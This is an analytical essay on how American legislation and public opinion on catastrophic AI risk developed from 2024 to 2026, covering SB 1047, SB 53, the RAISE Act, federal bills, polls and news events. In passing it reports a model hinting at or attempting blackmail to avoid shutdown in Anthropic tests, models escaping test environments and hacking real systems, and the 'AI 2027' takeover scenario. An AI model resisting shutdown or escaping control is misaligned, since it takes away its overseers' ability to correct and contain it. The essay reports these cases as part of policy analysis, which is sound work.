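Part of this question may be answerable from existing data. Hoes and Gilardi asked all their participants about existential risk, including one group that had read only about immediate harms and another that had read nothing. Comparing these two groups would show whether news of everyday harms makes catastrophe seem more likely. Their article concentrates on the opposite question, but they have made the data public.

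A full test would need to follow people for longer. Researchers could randomly divide a nationally representative sample into five groups. The first would see no message, the second a message about jobs or children, the third a message about China and national security, and the fourth a message about extinction. The fifth would see the sequence that Engagious used, which moves from everyday harms through a real incident to catastrophe. Three months later, before mentioning AI, interviewers would ask an open question about what could end humanity. Then they would ask how likely an AI catastrophe is, and finally invite people to write to an elected representative in their own words.

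The content of the letters would matter as much as the number of people who wrote them. A thousand letters asking for age limits would show that a message about children had moved people to act, but not on catastrophic risk.

Such a study would have to be large, though not impossibly so. Suppose that 30 percent of people would name AI without any message, and that researchers want an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise to 35 percent. The usual formula gives the number needed in each group:

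n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

n = 7.84 × (0.2100 + 0.2275) / 0.0025 ≈ 1,370

A study with five groups would need about 6,900 people to finish it. If a third dropped out, it would have to start with roughly 10,300, slightly fewer than Hoes and Gilardi recruited for their three studies together.

Even this would test only how people respond to a message once they receive it. To find out whether a campaign can reach them, advocates could advertise in some randomly chosen cities and not in others, then compare local news coverage and the letters that lawmakers receive. If people in the cities with advertisements about jobs named AI as a threat to humanity no more often than people elsewhere, the focus on everyday harms would not have drawn their attention to catastrophic risk, even if many of them had signed petitions.

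## California's AI safety bill of 2024 and the laws that followed

Advocates rarely used public campaigning, lobbying and reframing to support the same proposal in 2024. The main exception was California's Senate Bill 1047, which Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced on 7 February. It would have required developers of the most powerful AI models to take precautions against mass casualties. Both chambers passed it by wide margins, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September.

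### What the bill required

The *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), whose final text is in AGORA, a database of AI laws, covered new models whose training used more than 10²⁶ mathematical operations and cost more than $100 million. It also covered companies that adapted such a model with further training, if that training cost over $10 million and used at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations. No model known at the time had used more than 10²⁶ operations, so the rules would have first applied to the next generation.

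Developers had to guard against "critical harm", which the bill defined as any of the following:

- mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- mass casualties, or at least $500 million of damage, from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure
- mass casualties, or at least $500 million of damage, from a model that acts with little human oversight and does something that would be a serious crime if a person did it
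- other harms of comparable severity

Harm did not count if the model had only supplied information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere.

The third category covers loss of control but doesn't use that phrase. The bill's opening findings mention weapons of mass destruction and cyberattacks, but not extinction. The bill's supporters described it in similar terms. Economic Security Project Action's *Registered Voter Omnibus* (2024), a survey for one of the bill's sponsors, gave voters three examples of catastrophic harm: disrupting the financial system, shutting down the power grid and creating biological weapons.

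The bill required developers to protect a covered model against theft, build in a way to shut it down completely, and publish a safety plan before training it. Before releasing the model, they had to test whether it could cause critical harm, and they could not release it if the risk was unreasonable. Outside auditors would check compliance every year from 2026. The bill would also create a state board to oversee these models and planned CalCompute, a public computing cluster.

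### Who fought over it

In California, outside groups can formally sponsor a bill by helping to write and promote it. SB 1047 had three sponsors: the lobbying arm of CAIS, the youth group Encode Justice, and Economic Security California Action, a progressive nonprofit. Astral Codex Ten's *SB 1047 Our Side of the Story*, a blog post based mostly on anonymous supporters, credits Economic Security California Action with the idea for CalCompute and says that "some kind of deal" combined the two wish lists. People who cared about access to computing therefore had a reason to support a bill about catastrophic risk.

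The public campaign for the bill drew on support from the scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, and more than 120 Hollywood figures. Dean Ball, a policy researcher who opposed the bill, wrote that some of the actors dismissed catastrophic risk and supported the bill only because they disliked AI. If he was right, their support brought the bill publicity and votes but didn't show that concern about catastrophe had spread to Hollywood.

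Google, Meta, OpenAI and many trade associations opposed SB 1047. According to Carnegie Endowment (2024), they predicted that regulating how companies develop models, rather than how people use them, would hamper innovation. The American Prospect reported that the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz hired a lobbyist with personal ties to Newsom, and that Y Combinator, which funds start-ups, hired its first lobbyist in the state. Eight Democrats in Congress asked Newsom to veto the bill on 15 August, and Nancy Pelosi, the former House speaker, criticised it the next day. One of the eight, Ro Khanna, later took part in the June 2025 hearing at which House members discussed the dangers of advanced AI. A politician's opposition to SB 1047 is therefore poor evidence that they thought the danger was imaginary.

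Wiener made substantial concessions to win over critics. According to the Center for AI Safety (CAIS)'s *AI Safety Newsletter #40*, Anthropic had asked him to abolish a planned regulatory division and limit penalties imposed before any harm occurred. In August he removed the division, the threat of perjury charges, and the attorney general's power to sue over careless safety practices before a dangerous event. Anthropic then wrote that the bill's "benefits likely outweigh its costs". Elon Musk endorsed it days after talking to Dan Hendrycks of CAIS, who had helped draft it.

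The Senate had passed an earlier version by 32 votes to 1 in May. The Assembly passed the amended bill by 48 to 16 on 28 August, and the Senate approved the changes by 30 to 9 the next day. In all, 78 of California's 120 legislators voted for the final version. That is far more than the eight members of Congress whom Roll Call could name that June, although voting for a colleague's bill takes less conviction than writing one. The Assembly majority was six votes short of the two thirds needed to override a veto.

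### Why Newsom vetoed it

In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objected mainly to the bill's thresholds. He argued that size and cost were a poor guide to danger because smaller, specialised models might be as harmful as those the bill covered, and that the public might get "a false sense of security". He also objected that the bill imposed strict standards on a large system's most basic functions, regardless of whether anyone was using it in a risky setting.

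In his veto message, Newsom wrote that California "cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe" and disagreed with people who see no problem to solve. But he contrasted SB 1047 with more than a dozen bills on "specific, known risks" that he had signed in the previous 30 days. Those risks included deepfakes, privacy and disruption to the workforce. California passed laws on everyday harms that year while the bill on catastrophe failed, which fits the case for reframing.

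Supporters doubted that Newsom's stated reasons were his real ones. Astral Codex Ten pointed out that nobody in the debate had asked for rules on small models. It blamed investors to whom Newsom owed political favours, but this was a guess by the losing side, and the post admitted to not fully understanding why the leading suspect cared. A more charitable explanation is that Newsom wanted to regulate uses instead of models. Rules on use would work for a company that gives legal advice with AI, but a terrorist who adapts a model to design a pathogen will not comply with them.

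### The rival polls

Both sides told Newsom that Californians agreed with them. The CAIS lobbying arm commissioned a poll in May that found 77 percent support for the bill. The Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute (AIPI), which favours regulation, found majority support in several polls between July and September. In August, the California Chamber of Commerce promoted a poll in which more people opposed the bill than supported it.

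| Poll | Date (2024) | What the question told people | Support | Oppose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIPI | July | Safety tests, and liability for catastrophic harm; arguments for and against | 59% | 20% |
| Bold Decision | 9–12 August | A new state agency, large fines for small startups, companies leaving California | 28% | 46% |
| AIPI with Dean Ball | 13–14 September | Safety protocols, audits, a new board and lawsuits; arguments for and against | 62% | 25% |

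The July figures come from AIPI's *SB 1047 Survey* (2024). AIPI's *Californians Support Strong Version of SB1047, Disagree With Anthropic's Proposed Changes* reports that in early August 65 percent were in favour and 25 percent against, a 40-point lead for the bill. In the Chamber's poll that month, the bill trailed by 18 points. Public opinion does not move 58 points in a few days, so most of the gap must come from how the pollsters asked the question.

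The full questionnaire is in *California Statewide Survey regarding AI* (Rosenblatt, 2024). Before reading about the bill, respondents read that AI could bring California $400 billion in investment and up to 11 million jobs within five years. In the next question, they read that small startups might have to pay "tens of millions of dollars in fines" if they disobeyed "state bureaucrats". That question gave no argument in favour of the bill and did not mention weapons, cyberattacks or safety tests. It was also misleading about who would pay, because the bill covered a startup's model only if the startup had spent at least $100 million training it or $10 million adapting it. The Chamber told The American Prospect that the wording came from the bill's text on penalties.

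AIPI's questions were fairer, but AIPI wants regulation, so it agreed on the wording of its September poll with Ball. AIPI's *2.5x More Voters Support SB1047 than Oppose it in Collaborative Poll* reports the results from 1,018 likely voters. The first question mentioned both the fear that the bill would harm open-source AI (models that anyone can download and change) and the fear of cyberattacks and biological weapons. Sixty-two percent supported the bill.

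That support weakened as the same people read more. After a fuller set of arguments, 54 percent agreed more with the supporters and 28 percent with the opponents. When the question named prominent people on each side, including Hinton and Musk for the bill and Pelosi against it, the split was 48 to 33. The three questions were not identical, so comparing them shows only roughly how much support fell, but many of the 62 percent evidently were not firm in their view.

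Wording also changed the answer on who should regulate. Rosenblatt found that 51 percent preferred the federal government and 25 percent the state. In the September poll, 47 percent wanted California to lead if Congress did not act, and 34 percent wanted only federal rules. Someone who thought Congress should act but probably would not could have given the more popular answer in both polls.

The September poll is the best estimate of what voters thought of the bill after hearing it explained. But neither it nor the other polls with published questions can show how many voters had already heard of the bill, so none of them measures whether the fight over it had made catastrophic risk more visible.

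### Did the fight keep the risk in the news?

On the day of the veto, the bill's sponsors said SB 1047 had brought AI safety to the "forefront of a national movement for action" (Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action, *Governor Newsom Vetoes AI Safety Bill SB 1047, Disappointing Advocates*, 2024). Newsom wrote that the bill had "magnified the conversation" about AI's threats. Bailey (2024), in *Why the Veto of California Senate Bill 1047*, welcomed the veto but called the debate "an encouraging sign that policymakers are awakening". Newsom's and Bailey's remarks carry more weight than the sponsors', because neither man had a reason to flatter the campaign.

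A legislative fight also gives reporters a series of dated events to cover. Goldman (2024) called the bill a "flashpoint" in *California AI bill SB-1047 sparks fierce debate*, published in Fortune on 15 July. The amendments, Pelosi's statement, Musk's endorsement, two floor votes and the veto followed over the next eleven weeks. The Gladstone report in March and the employees' letter in June had each produced a shorter burst of stories.

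Much of this publicity came from the opponents. KQED observed that Silicon Valley's lobbying groups had mostly kept their complaints about California's AI bills inside Sacramento, with SB 1047 as the exception. CJR, a magazine about journalism, called it the only state bill that had tried to deal with AI's risks broadly, when 31 states had passed some kind of AI law. Other bills concerned the same technology, and some dealt with harms that people could already see, but SB 1047 seems to have drawn more attention because large companies fought it in public.

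The coverage was only partly about catastrophe. CJR's review explained the danger of engineered weapons, but gave more space to liability and to fears that the bill would slow innovation or strengthen the largest companies. It also quoted Yann LeCun's view that the bill rested on a "completely hypothetical science fiction scenario". Readers who followed the story would have learned that some serious people feared a disaster while others found the idea silly.

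No published count compares coverage before, during and after the fight. *Are AI Risks Priced in the U.S. Stock Market?* comes closest, tracking the subjects of AI-risk articles in The Wall Street Journal daily. State legislation, the EU's AI Act and presidential orders were among the causes of the largest peaks in one of its series. But it is unclear from the paper whether that legislation included SB 1047, and the software used classified the series as news about misinformation. It gave no weight to the category for AI safety failures, where loss of control belongs. An evaluator who looked only at the labels could therefore mistake coverage of a fight over AI-made weapons for coverage of misinformation.

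The available measures show no rise in public attention. Worldwide Google searches for "AI extinction" and "AI regulation" stayed very low throughout 2024, and YouGov's measure of concern about extinction was slightly lower two months after the veto than soon after Wiener introduced the bill. These measures are crude for a dispute in one state. A surge of interest in California could be too small to show up in worldwide totals, and people who wanted to know about the bill may have searched for its number. Still, the bill can't have greatly increased public attention across the country.

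Some critics thought the bill's defeat mattered more than the attention it drew. The Pelican Institute's *The Meteoric Rise and Spectacular Fall of CA's SB1047* took the veto as a hopeful sign that "visions of robot apocalypse" were giving way to a calmer view of the technology. Techdirt presented the bill as a cautionary tale, in which strict liability rules caught academics and startup founders off guard and provoked them into organising against it. Technologists did push back, but the bill won the votes of almost two thirds of the legislature, and the governor who vetoed it said he shared its aim. The campaign was weak only in its influence on the governor, where its opponents had older friendships and better-connected lobbyists.

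SB 1047 was probably the main reason that people who follow technology or politics kept reading about catastrophic risk in the summer of 2024. No other campaign that year produced so many news events over so long a period. Nothing suggests that it reached people who follow neither subject. It does seem to have reached a new audience on the left, where the magazines Jacobin and Current Affairs ran sympathetic articles. But the editor of Current Affairs said that using AI himself had changed his mind, so the bill may have done more to prompt him to write than to make him worry.

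### From the veto to SB 53

On the day of the veto, Newsom announced that he had enlisted experts to help the state, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024). One of them, Fei-Fei Li, had argued against SB 1047, and the bill's supporters expected little from the group. But the group took up several of the bill's ideas. The draft of *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) had sections on transparency, outside risk assessment and reporting harmful incidents, and the final version that June called for transparency rules and whistleblower protections.

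Wiener introduced a narrower bill, SB 53, in January 2025. Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after the veto, and it became the first American law aimed mainly at catastrophic risk from AI. CalMatters' *Require AI to test for 'catastrophic' risk* explains that the law counts a risk as catastrophic if a model could kill or injure at least 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. Large developers must publish how they assess such risks, and the law protects employees who report them. According to an analysis by the California Assembly, legislators cut some requirements before the bill passed, so companies with revenue below $500 million have to produce only a simpler report, and some kinds of safety incident count only if they cause actual harm. SB 53 also lacks the earlier bill's shutdown requirement and its ban on releasing a model that poses an unreasonable risk.

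After the veto, Ball had suggested considering SB 1047's provisions on audits, whistleblower protection and transparency separately. California later did so, whether or not anyone took his advice. SB 53 dealt with transparency and whistleblowers. In September 2026, Newsom signed SB 813, under which the state will designate independent organisations to assess new frontier models, and AB 1405, which creates a register of AI auditors. LaCasse (2026) notes in *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* that neither contains the "kill switch" from the 2024 bill.

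SB 53 passes both the timing and specificity checks. Catastrophic risk is its stated subject, and Wiener introduced it when YouGov's measure of concern was near its lowest point, so the later rise in concern can't explain why the bill existed, though it may have made the bill easier to sign. The link to 2024 is well documented, since the same senator wrote both bills and the governor's experts worked in between. This sequence fits Kingdon's policy window theory, because a draft that had failed once was ready when the politics improved. But SB 53 is a law about company reports, and such a law can work for years without keeping the public aware of catastrophic risk.

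New York followed with the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed on 19 December 2025. It also targeted catastrophic risk, and the version that legislators passed that June covered harms that kill or seriously injure at least 100 people or cause at least $1 billion in damage. Hochul signed on condition that legislators amend it to resemble California's law more closely. Because California's law influenced New York's, New York can't serve as a comparison group for California, but the influence suggests that the fight over SB 1047 affected more than one state.

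### The vote to keep state laws

Both laws depended on a 2025 Senate vote that was mostly about issues other than catastrophic risk. Congressional Republicans had tried to bar states from regulating AI for ten years through a clause in that year's budget bill, but the Senate removed it on 1 July by 99 votes to 1. Marsha Blackburn, the Tennessee Republican who led the effort to remove it, argued that technology companies would exploit children, artists and conservatives if states could not act. Republican governors objected that the clause took away their states' powers.

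Advocacy groups chose the same argument. Common Sense Media's *New Poll Reveals Strong Bipartisan Opposition to Proposed Ban* reported that 59 percent of voters opposed the clause. When told that the clause could weaken protections for children online, 70 percent said Congress should not stop states from regulating. The two questions also differ in other ways, but the second shows which argument the group expected to work.

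If the clause had become law, California and New York might have been unable to enforce the rules they adopted later that year. Concern for children and for states' powers therefore protected laws about mass casualties, much as supporters of reframing predict. But this did not make catastrophic risk more visible, because a senator could vote against the clause without having heard of that risk.

By June 2026, campaigners were naming the risk more openly. Tech Oversight Project's *Obernolte and Trahan's Constituents Oppose Their Efforts to Weaken AI Laws* (2026) attacked a new bill from Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan that would block state laws on how companies develop models. The group commissioned polls in both members' districts and put "AI catastrophic risk protection" ahead of chatbot safety in its summary. Two years earlier, Trahan had joined Elizabeth Warren in questioning OpenAI about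 its employees' warnings.

### The federal bills of 2026

Bernie Sanders, an independent senator, and Greg Casar, a House Democrat, announced a far stricter proposal on 3 September 2026. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) called Sanders the first prominent American politician to seek an outright ban on superintelligence. Sanders and Casar, in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, define superintelligence as either a system that can match or exceed human abilities across a broad range of tasks or one capable of planning and carrying out "the disempowerment of humanity". The first definition is much broader than the usual meaning of superintelligence because it includes systems that only match human abilities.

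The proposal would also pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency had written safety rules. Individuals who broke the ban could face up to 20 years in prison, and companies could face the "corporate death penalty". According to *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from Sen. Bernie Sanders' office, the bill responds to recent cases in which AI systems escaped their developers' control and hacked other companies.

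It therefore easily passes the specificity check, but given its timing, advocates deserve little credit for it. The same is true of two milder efforts. On the day of the Sanders announcement, Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, introduced the Stop Rogue AI Act, which Common Dreams describes as a plan for voluntary standards. A week later, LaCasse relayed reports that Amy Klobuchar, Ted Cruz and John Thune were negotiating a safety bill in the Senate, largely because of an Anthropic researcher's resignation. Advocates may have supplied some of the language, but lawmakers took up the subject because of events. Ted Lieu, who had said in 2024 that he could not legislate on fear alone, was by then calling for a federal kill switch.

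| Measure | Result | Main public argument |
|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 | Passed, then vetoed, September 2024 | Catastrophic risk |
| Ten-year limit on state AI laws | Senate removed it, July 2025 | Children, artists and states' powers |
| SB 53 | Enacted, September 2025 | Catastrophic risk |
| RAISE Act | Enacted, December 2025 | Catastrophic risk |
| SB 813 and AB 1405 | Enacted, September 2026 | Independent checks on AI models |
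| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Announced, September 2026 | Loss of control |
| Stop Rogue AI Act | Introduced, September 2026 | AI agents acting on their own |

The proposals that address loss of control most explicitly are the furthest from becoming law. Proposing a ban is much easier than passing one, so counting bills introduced would make 2026 look far more successful than counting laws enacted.

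### The midterm elections

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026, after a campaign in which AI was newly prominent. According to *The 2026 Midterms and AI*, by the law firm WilmerHale, candidates of both parties talked about lost jobs, electricity bills that voters blamed on data centres, and children's use of chatbots. This focus on everyday harms fits The Argument's finding that few of the voters who expected extinction ranked AI among their top issues.

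Transformer, in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, judged that AI decided few votes outside some local races and ballot measures. Campaign groups that wanted stronger safety rules still did well, while those funded by the AI industry did poorly. The safety groups' victories do not show that voters were worried about catastrophe, because a group can support candidates who favour safety laws with advertisements about other issues. Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat who wants a House committee on AI with subpoena power, told Politico before the election that AI was consistently among the top issues, and perhaps the top one, for voters he met back home, but he did not say which of its dangers they raised.

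## What brought concern back in 2025 and 2026

By the 2026 midterms AI was a campaign issue, and advocates want some of the credit for reviving concern about it. The rival explanation is that new models, accidents and one resignation revived concern, and would have done so even if nobody had campaigned in 2024. Concern should have risen after the advocates' books, letters and videos if they were responsible, but after the events if those were the cause, even in months when advocates published little.

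### The candidate causes

Several of the events that may have revived concern happened without any involvement from advocates. On 20 January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that came close to OpenAI's best at what appeared to be a fraction of the cost. A week later the chipmaker Nvidia lost nearly $600 billion in market value in a day. In April 2026 Anthropic gave its Mythos Preview model only to selected organisations because of its hacking ability. That summer OpenAI and Anthropic announced, about a week apart, that their models had broken out of test environments and got into real computer systems without permission. Both companies paused some of their testing while they added safeguards, according to *Gambling with our lives* (2026), an Associated Press report published by Fortune. Steady improvement in the models, which has no single date, lay behind all of these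 events.

Other events began inside the companies, and advocates helped spread the news. The largest was Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic on 8 September 2026. Others included calls for slower development, from employees in July and from their bosses in September.

The remaining possible causes were publications by advocates themselves. "AI 2027", published on 3 April 2025, describes a scenario in which AI systems take over AI research and, in one of its two endings, exterminate humanity. Its lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, had left OpenAI in 2024 and signed that year's employees' letter. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, was published on 16 September 2025. On 22 October, the Future of Life Institute released a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and the public strongly supports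 it. The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Steve Bannon, a former adviser to President Trump.

Safety groups also began paying people who already had an audience. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* describes an eight-week fellowship for experienced video creators, who had to devote 60 percent of their output to AI's effects on society. The Future of Life Institute planned to spend $100,000 a month on such content.

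| Candidate | Date | Size or reach | Advocates' part |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's R1 | January 2025 | Nvidia lost nearly $600 billion of its value in a day | None |
| "AI 2027" | April 2025 | Vice President JD Vance said he had read it | Made it |
| *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* | September 2025 | New York Times bestseller | Made it |
| Superintelligence statement | October 2025 | More than 100,000 signatures | Made it |
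| Sponsored videos | 2025 and 2026 | 1.6 million and 1.8 million views for two that ControlAI paid for | Made them |
| Mythos Preview | April 2026 | Selected organisations only | None |
| Escapes from test environments | Summer 2026 | Models from two companies | None |
| Calls for a slowdown | July and September 2026 | More than 1,100 employees, then Dario Amodei, Sam Altman and Elon Musk | Spread them |
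| Coxon's resignation | September 2026 | 173 million views | Spread it |

The sorting is rough because a company's finding and an advocate's publicity can be hard to separate. Drew Spartz, who runs a YouTube channel on AI safety, made a video about a test at Anthropic in which a chatbot that faced shutdown hinted at using blackmail to prevent it. The video flopped. Spartz then replaced "blackmail" in the title with "murder", a detail from deep in Anthropic's paper, and the video drew 10 million views.

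### The timing check

YouGov's polls divide the period before the 2026 incidents into three intervals. The last column gives the share of people who expected AI to affect society negatively.

| Interval | What happened in it | Concerned about extinction | Negative for society |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 to March 2025 | DeepSeek | 36% to 37% | 34% to 40% |
| March to June 2025 | "AI 2027" | 37% to 43% | 40% to 47% |
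| June 2025 to early April 2026 | The book, the superintelligence statement, sponsored videos | 43% to 45% | 47% to 46% |

YouGov detected no clear change in concern about extinction after the DeepSeek news. It measured a rise of one point, but with samples of this size the true change could be anywhere from a four-point fall to a six-point rise, so a small effect is possible but a large one is not. This is unsurprising, since most of the DeepSeek story was about Chinese competition and share prices.

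General pessimism rose six points over the same months, and the share of people who wanted much more regulation went from 34 to 41 percent. These increases are weak evidence of a DeepSeek effect, because the December poll had found people unusually relaxed, and by March 2025 Americans were only about as gloomy as they had been a year earlier. Some of the change in mood was probably real, whatever caused it, because if an odd December sample were the whole reason, concern about extinction should have rebounded too, and it did not.

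The first clear rise in extinction concern came between March and June 2025. That was before the book, the superintelligence statement and the events of 2026, so they could not have started the revival. "AI 2027" could have, and so could other events that spring. On 22 May, Anthropic disclosed that its new model, Claude Opus 4, had tried to blackmail an engineer in a test. A few days later, the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, warned that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level office jobs.

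The warning about jobs is the easiest explanation to dismiss, because people became more afraid of extinction without becoming more worried about their own work. Workers' worry about losing their jobs was about the same in June as a year earlier, and according to YouGov, the share who expected AI to reduce the number of jobs in their industry had dropped from 48 percent in August 2024 to 31 percent.

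"AI 2027" is harder to assess. It came out at the right time and was about the right subject. An April poll put general pessimism at 41 percent, one point above March, so nearly all of that spring's increase in pessimism came later. There was no April reading on extinction. The essay would also have needed an enormous audience. A rise of six points is nearly 16 million adults. In the Existential Risk Observatory's experiments, about 40 percent of the people who saw one article or video about extinction gave AI a higher place among its likely causes. If the essay had worked equally well, and nobody had forgotten it, the number of adults it needed to reach was:

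15.6 million ÷ 0.4 = 39 million

Few essays reach 39 million American readers, so most of those people would have had to hear the essay's argument second-hand, through news reports, podcasts and videos. That is possible, but there is no evidence that it happened.

The third interval is the most awkward for advocates because concern about extinction rose by only two points, well within chance, despite their bestseller, their largest petition since 2023 and their first sponsored videos. The polls could have missed an effect of up to seven points. But other worries had levelled off too. The share of people who were very concerned about deepfakes was 63 percent in both June 2025 and YouGov's spring 2026 poll, and worry about dependence on technology went from 50 to 49 percent. The public seems to have become more anxious about AI in the spring of 2025 and then stayed at about that level for most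 of a year, while advocates were busier than ever.

Yudkowsky and Soares's book may have made readers who were already worried think of AI more readily when asked an open question, even if their answer to YouGov stayed the same. Unprompted awareness among the Observatory's participants rose by nine points between April 2024 and December 2025. However, DeepSeek, "AI 2027", the book and the statement all fell between those two surveys, so their effects can't be separated.

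### Did people notice the models improving?

The simplest version of the rival explanation is that AI got much better, people noticed, and they became afraid. YouGov's figures don't support it, at least up to the spring of 2026. In March 2025, 13 percent of Americans thought AI was already more intelligent than people and another 47 percent thought it likely to become so, 60 percent in all. A year later the total was 54 percent:

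z = (0.54 − 0.60) / √(0.570 × 0.430 × (1/1,132 + 1/1,099)) = −0.06 / 0.0210 = −2.9

Belief in very capable AI fell (z = −2.2 after the usual allowance for weighting), while fear of extinction rose by eight points. The share who thought superhuman AI "not likely at all" rose from 9 to 14 percent.

Most people did not become worried by watching AI and concluding that it would soon surpass them. Progress could still have mattered indirectly, by frightening the researchers and officials the public then heard from. It also allowed models to break out of their test environments.

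Mythos had no obvious effect on the public either. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports two surveys of the same national panel, one in February and March and the other in June and July, with 1,241 people taking part in both. The restricted release of Mythos came between the two surveys. The share who had heard at least a moderate amount about AI was 78 percent before and 76 percent after. The share who expected AI to harm the country fell from 42 to 39 percent, a change that could easily be due to chance.

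Over those four months, opinion did shift on another AI question. Opposition to new data centres in people's own area rose from 49 to 61 percent, and from 39 to 54 percent among Republicans, so four months was long enough for the panel to show a large change. But the Annenberg Public Policy Center did not ask about extinction, so Mythos may have changed minds on that subject without making anyone more pessimistic about AI in general. It certainly alarmed members of Congress, who are a different audience from the public.

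### The summer of 2026

Unprompted awareness reached 34 percent that summer. The Existential Risk Observatory had published the figure by 30 August, more than a week before Coxon resigned, so Coxon cannot have caused it. The Observatory thinks the curve is steepening, and the monthly rates do look different:

April 2024 to December 2025: 9 points ÷ 20 months = 0.45 points a month

December 2025 to August 2026: 10 points ÷ 8 months = 1.25 points a month

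With only 300 people in each survey, however, the standard error of the difference between those rates is about 0.56 points, which gives a z of 1.4. Awareness clearly rose, but it is only a reasonable guess that it rose faster in 2026 than before.

The escapes are the most obvious possible cause, because they came at the right time and were about loss of control. General pessimism also seems to have stopped growing by then. Bloomberg's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026) reports that 55 percent of respondents to a March Quinnipiac poll expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, 11 points more than in April 2025. The figure was no higher in September, so the new awareness of extinction risk was not just part of growing pessimism about AI.

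In mid-August, however, most people in Engagious's focus groups had never heard of the OpenAI model that hacked Hugging Face, so the incident can't have changed their opinions much. But the Observatory's participants probably follow AI news more closely than most people, so the escapes may have raised awareness among them well before the rest of the country heard the story.

When participants did hear it, several thought of *2001: A Space Odyssey* and *Terminator*. The script had encouraged this somewhat by mentioning Hollywood. Still, the incident gave them a reason to take seriously an idea they had known for years as entertainment.

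### Jacob Coxon's resignation

Coxon was 27 and had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model. In seven posts on X, he announced that he had quit and said both companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". He added that people who build AI sincerely believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade.

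paddo (2026), in *I Agree With Jacob*, a software blog, counted 169 million views by 13 September, 28 times as many as Jan Leike's resignation from OpenAI had drawn in 2024. Twelve days later the total was 173 million, so nearly all of the attention came in the first week. Fortune wrote that the posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, but X counts views, and one person can account for many of them. Many of those people also live outside the United States.

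In the Prospect article *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, the science writer Philip Ball points out that nothing Coxon said was new. He mentions Bostrom's 2014 book, Stephen Hawking's prophecies and Hinton's departure from Google, and asks why a junior researcher's posts made such an impact. He tentatively suggests that the posts were the last straw for a public already uneasy about AI.

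Comparing Coxon with Leike narrows the possible explanations. Each left a leading laboratory and said it was neglecting safety, and Leike was far more senior. But Coxon's message was blunter, since he talked about everyone dying, whereas Leike had complained about priorities. Coxon also had unusual support from inside the company. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet, according to *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026). Hubinger put the chance of extinction above 10 percent. Amodei then said he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed.

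Agreement from the boss alone was not enough in 2024, when Altman conceded that Leike was right and OpenAI had "a lot more to do". The escapes are a better explanation, because anyone who doubted Coxon could look up two recent cases in which a laboratory had lost control of a model. But the two resignations were more than two years apart and differed in too many ways to tell how much each difference mattered.

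His main effect was probably on salience. Johnston (2026), in *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, cites Blue Rose Research polling that suggested AI gained more importance to the public in a week than in the whole previous year. Catastrophic risk had been weakest on salience, since in June only 6 percent of voters had ranked AI among their top two issues. Lakshya Jain of The Argument had compared the situation to abortion, where polls did not show how much the end of Roe v. Wade would hurt Republicans until it happened.

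The resignation received heavy news coverage. In *The AI Tipping Point*, a TIME feature published a week later, Perrigo (2026) credited Coxon with drawing attention to AI safety. Common Dreams published *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026) the next day, and Landymore (2026), in *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*, reported a Politico poll in which most people thought AI could destroy humanity. A poll taken after the resignation can't show how many people already thought so, but the 34 percent who named AI unprompted that summer suggest that many did.

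Coxon also gets credit for events that came before the resignation. In July, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies had asked for ways to pace development. Bernie Sanders announced his proposed ban on superintelligence five days before the resignation. Amodei, Altman and Musk did endorse pacing afterwards, and they got more press attention than the employees had. But each of them had signed one of the two famous warnings of 2023, and public concern gradually fell after those. A warning from the heads of the companies may draw attention only briefly.

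### What the work of 2024 contributed

Some of what advocates published in 2025 came from work they did during the dip. MIRI was writing its book, and Kokotajlo started the nonprofit behind "AI 2027" after leaving OpenAI. ControlAI began briefing British politicians that autumn. Sponsored videos came later, but they drew on years of earlier research. Jeffrey Ladish, a former Anthropic engineer who runs the research group Palisade, told the creators in Berkeley that there was now plenty of research on AI evading control and too few people to explain it. The Philadelphia Inquirer reported that wealthy donors had spent hundreds of millions of dollars over a decade on persuading elite institutions.

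Kokotajlo's earlier writing suggests that none of this would have found an audience if the models had not improved. In 2021 he published a similar year-by-year forecast, "What 2026 Looks Like", and few people outside the field noticed. Four years later the vice president was reading the new one. The second forecast had more authors and better graphics, and Kokotajlo had become known for quitting OpenAI, but the release of ChatGPT in between must account for much of the difference.

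Books can do better on their own. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* sold well in 2014, when no AI system could hold a decent conversation. But eight years later, only 7 percent of the Observatory's participants named AI as a possible cause of extinction. A good book on the subject could always find readers, but the idea did not spread far beyond them until there were concrete examples to show people.

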